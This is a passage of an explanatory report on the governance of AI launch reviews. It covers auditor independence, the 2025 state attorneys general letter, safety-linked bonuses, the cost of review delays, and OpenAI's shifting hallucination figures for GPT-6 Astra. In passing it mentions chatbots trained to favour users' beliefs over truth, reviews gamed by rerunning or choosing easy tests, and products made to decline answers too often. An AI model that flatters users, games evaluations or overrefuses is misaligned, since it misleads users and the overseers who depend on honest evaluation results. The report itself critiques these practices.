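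For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much independence would have achieved without the checks. A regulator could also punish the factories, while no law sets a maximum error rate for a chatbot. Still, the study is good evidence that an outside audit is unreliable if the company chooses and pays the auditor.

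Independent reviewers within a company also seem to help if they have enough power. In 2013 Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli compared American banks by the strength of their risk management, including whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks with stronger risk management before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it. Those banks may have been more cautious in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment.

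Deadlines can sway even reviewers who have the legal power to refuse approval. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approved just before its review deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. The agency disputed their data. If they were right, a fixed launch date could weaken an AI company's review even if the reviewers are free to block the release.

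*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that different research teams at OpenAI calculate their own metrics and send them to a central team for publication. This arrangement doesn't show who approves a launch or whether that person answers to the head of the product. The expert testers who were uneasy about the April 2025 GPT-4o update could advise against it but not stop it.

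### The attorneys general letter

In a letter dated 9 December, a group of US state Attorneys General (2025) asked 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Apple, to change who makes these decisions. PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix 'Delusion' Outputs by Chatbots* (2025) counts 42 signatories.

Their main concern was harm to children and vulnerable people, but they defined a "delusional output" as one that is false or likely to mislead the user. The definition covers a wrong museum date as well as a chatbot's claim to be alive. They also blamed training on human feedback for favouring users' beliefs over the truth, and cited OpenAI's own account of the GPT-4o update.

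The attorneys general listed 16 changes. Several of them concern the launch review:

- Separate "revenue optimization from decisions about model safety".
- Name the executives responsible for these outputs and for product releases.
- Tie safety results to the performance measures of staff and leaders, "instead of just user growth or revenue".
- Test models before release, publish the results, and let outsiders evaluate models without needing the company's approval to publish.
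- Recall a product if the company can't stop dangerous outputs.

Much of this comes, in places word for word, from proposals that Georgetown Law (2025) published a month earlier. The attorneys general left out two of the more demanding ideas: publishing who authorised each release, and ensuring that executive pay doesn't reward higher retention at the expense of safety. Georgetown Law also suggested asking companies how often a safety review had overridden a plan to make money. Readers would learn more about a launch review from that figure than from any description of the process, but no major AI company publishes it.

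The attorneys general asked the 13 companies to confirm by 16 January 2026 that they would make the changes. None appears to have published a reply, so it isn't known whether any agreed. Gizmodo points out that such letters have no legal force but put a warning on record, which can help in a later lawsuit. Florida, Arkansas, Iowa and West Virginia, whose attorneys general all signed the letter, sued OpenAI in 2026.

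It is also unclear how far a company can separate revenue from safety decisions. It can ensure that reviewers don't report to the head of growth or lose a bonus if a launch slips. But someone still has to decide how many errors a useful product may make, and a reviewer who is blamed for false answers but gets no credit for true ones would block too many releases. One solution is for senior managers to set the pass mark by weighing usefulness against errors, and for the reviewer to decide only whether the model meets it.

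### Bonuses tied to safety

Tying pay to safety gives the product team a reason to find errors before the reviewer does. In its 2025 financial year, after serious security breaches, Microsoft began basing part of its top executives' bonuses on cybersecurity. It isn't clear whether this made its products more secure, and no major AI company is known to have a similar bonus for factual accuracy.

A small safety bonus may not change a manager's decision to launch. Suppose a manager gets $100,000 for reaching a growth target, and delaying a launch to fix errors would lower the chance of reaching it from 60% to 40%. The delay then costs the manager $20,000 on average. Suppose the manager also has a $20,000 safety bonus, and launching on time carries a 30% chance that somebody discovers the errors and the manager loses it. That is an average loss of $6,000, so the manager still does better by launching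 on time. The safety bonus would have to be more than about $67,000 to make the delay worthwhile for the manager.

The company could instead improve its chance of finding errors. If it grades a sample after every launch and is certain to find the errors, a $20,000 bonus is enough to cancel the manager's gain from launching early. But the people who receive the bonus must not choose the questions or the grader. Otherwise they could earn it by testing easier questions, or by making the product decline to answer so often that it becomes useless.

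### Delay and box-ticking

A launch review can delay a more accurate model. Suppose a product gives 100 million answers a day, 7% of them false, and a new version would lower that to 5%. Holding the new version back for two weeks would result in 28 million extra false answers. A pass mark of 4% would do harm if it kept the old version in use. An update to an existing product should instead have to be no worse than the current version, with a separate limit for dangerous errors. A fixed pass mark is better suited to a new product, such as the Post's podcast, because the company can wait without leaving a less accurate version in use.

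Fifty people working eight hours a day could grade 4,600 answers, at 15 minutes each, in about three days, and they could do it while the A/B test is running. But fixing a model that fails could take weeks, and a company under pressure from a rival may not want to wait.

A review can also become a formality. The Gujarat auditors filed their reports but passed most of the polluting plants. An AI company could make its own review a formality by rerunning a test until it gets a good result, or by choosing a test that every recent model passes.

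OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra shows how a release decision could depend on which test result a company uses. According to Forlini, OpenAI changed the 4.2% hallucination rate in its launch post to 2% later that day, and then back to 4.2%. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. With a pass mark of 3%, Astra would have failed, passed and failed again within about a day, though OpenAI has not said that it had a pass mark.

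Outsiders can't tell whether normal variation between runs explains a change this large. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of questions in the test. With 200 questions, a measured rate of 4.2% would have a margin of error of about 2.8 points, so chance alone could explain a second result of 2%. With 10,000 questions, the margin would be about 0.4 points, and chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference.

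Companies also make honest mistakes in testing. Nineteen days after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health tests because it had configured the tests wrongly.

Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads research on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift in the last days before a launch and that companies should report what changed when they revise a score. The same rule would help inside a company. If the launch record includes every run, with its settings and number of questions, a reviewer who sees a rate of 2% will also see the earlier 4.2% and can ask for an explanation before signing.
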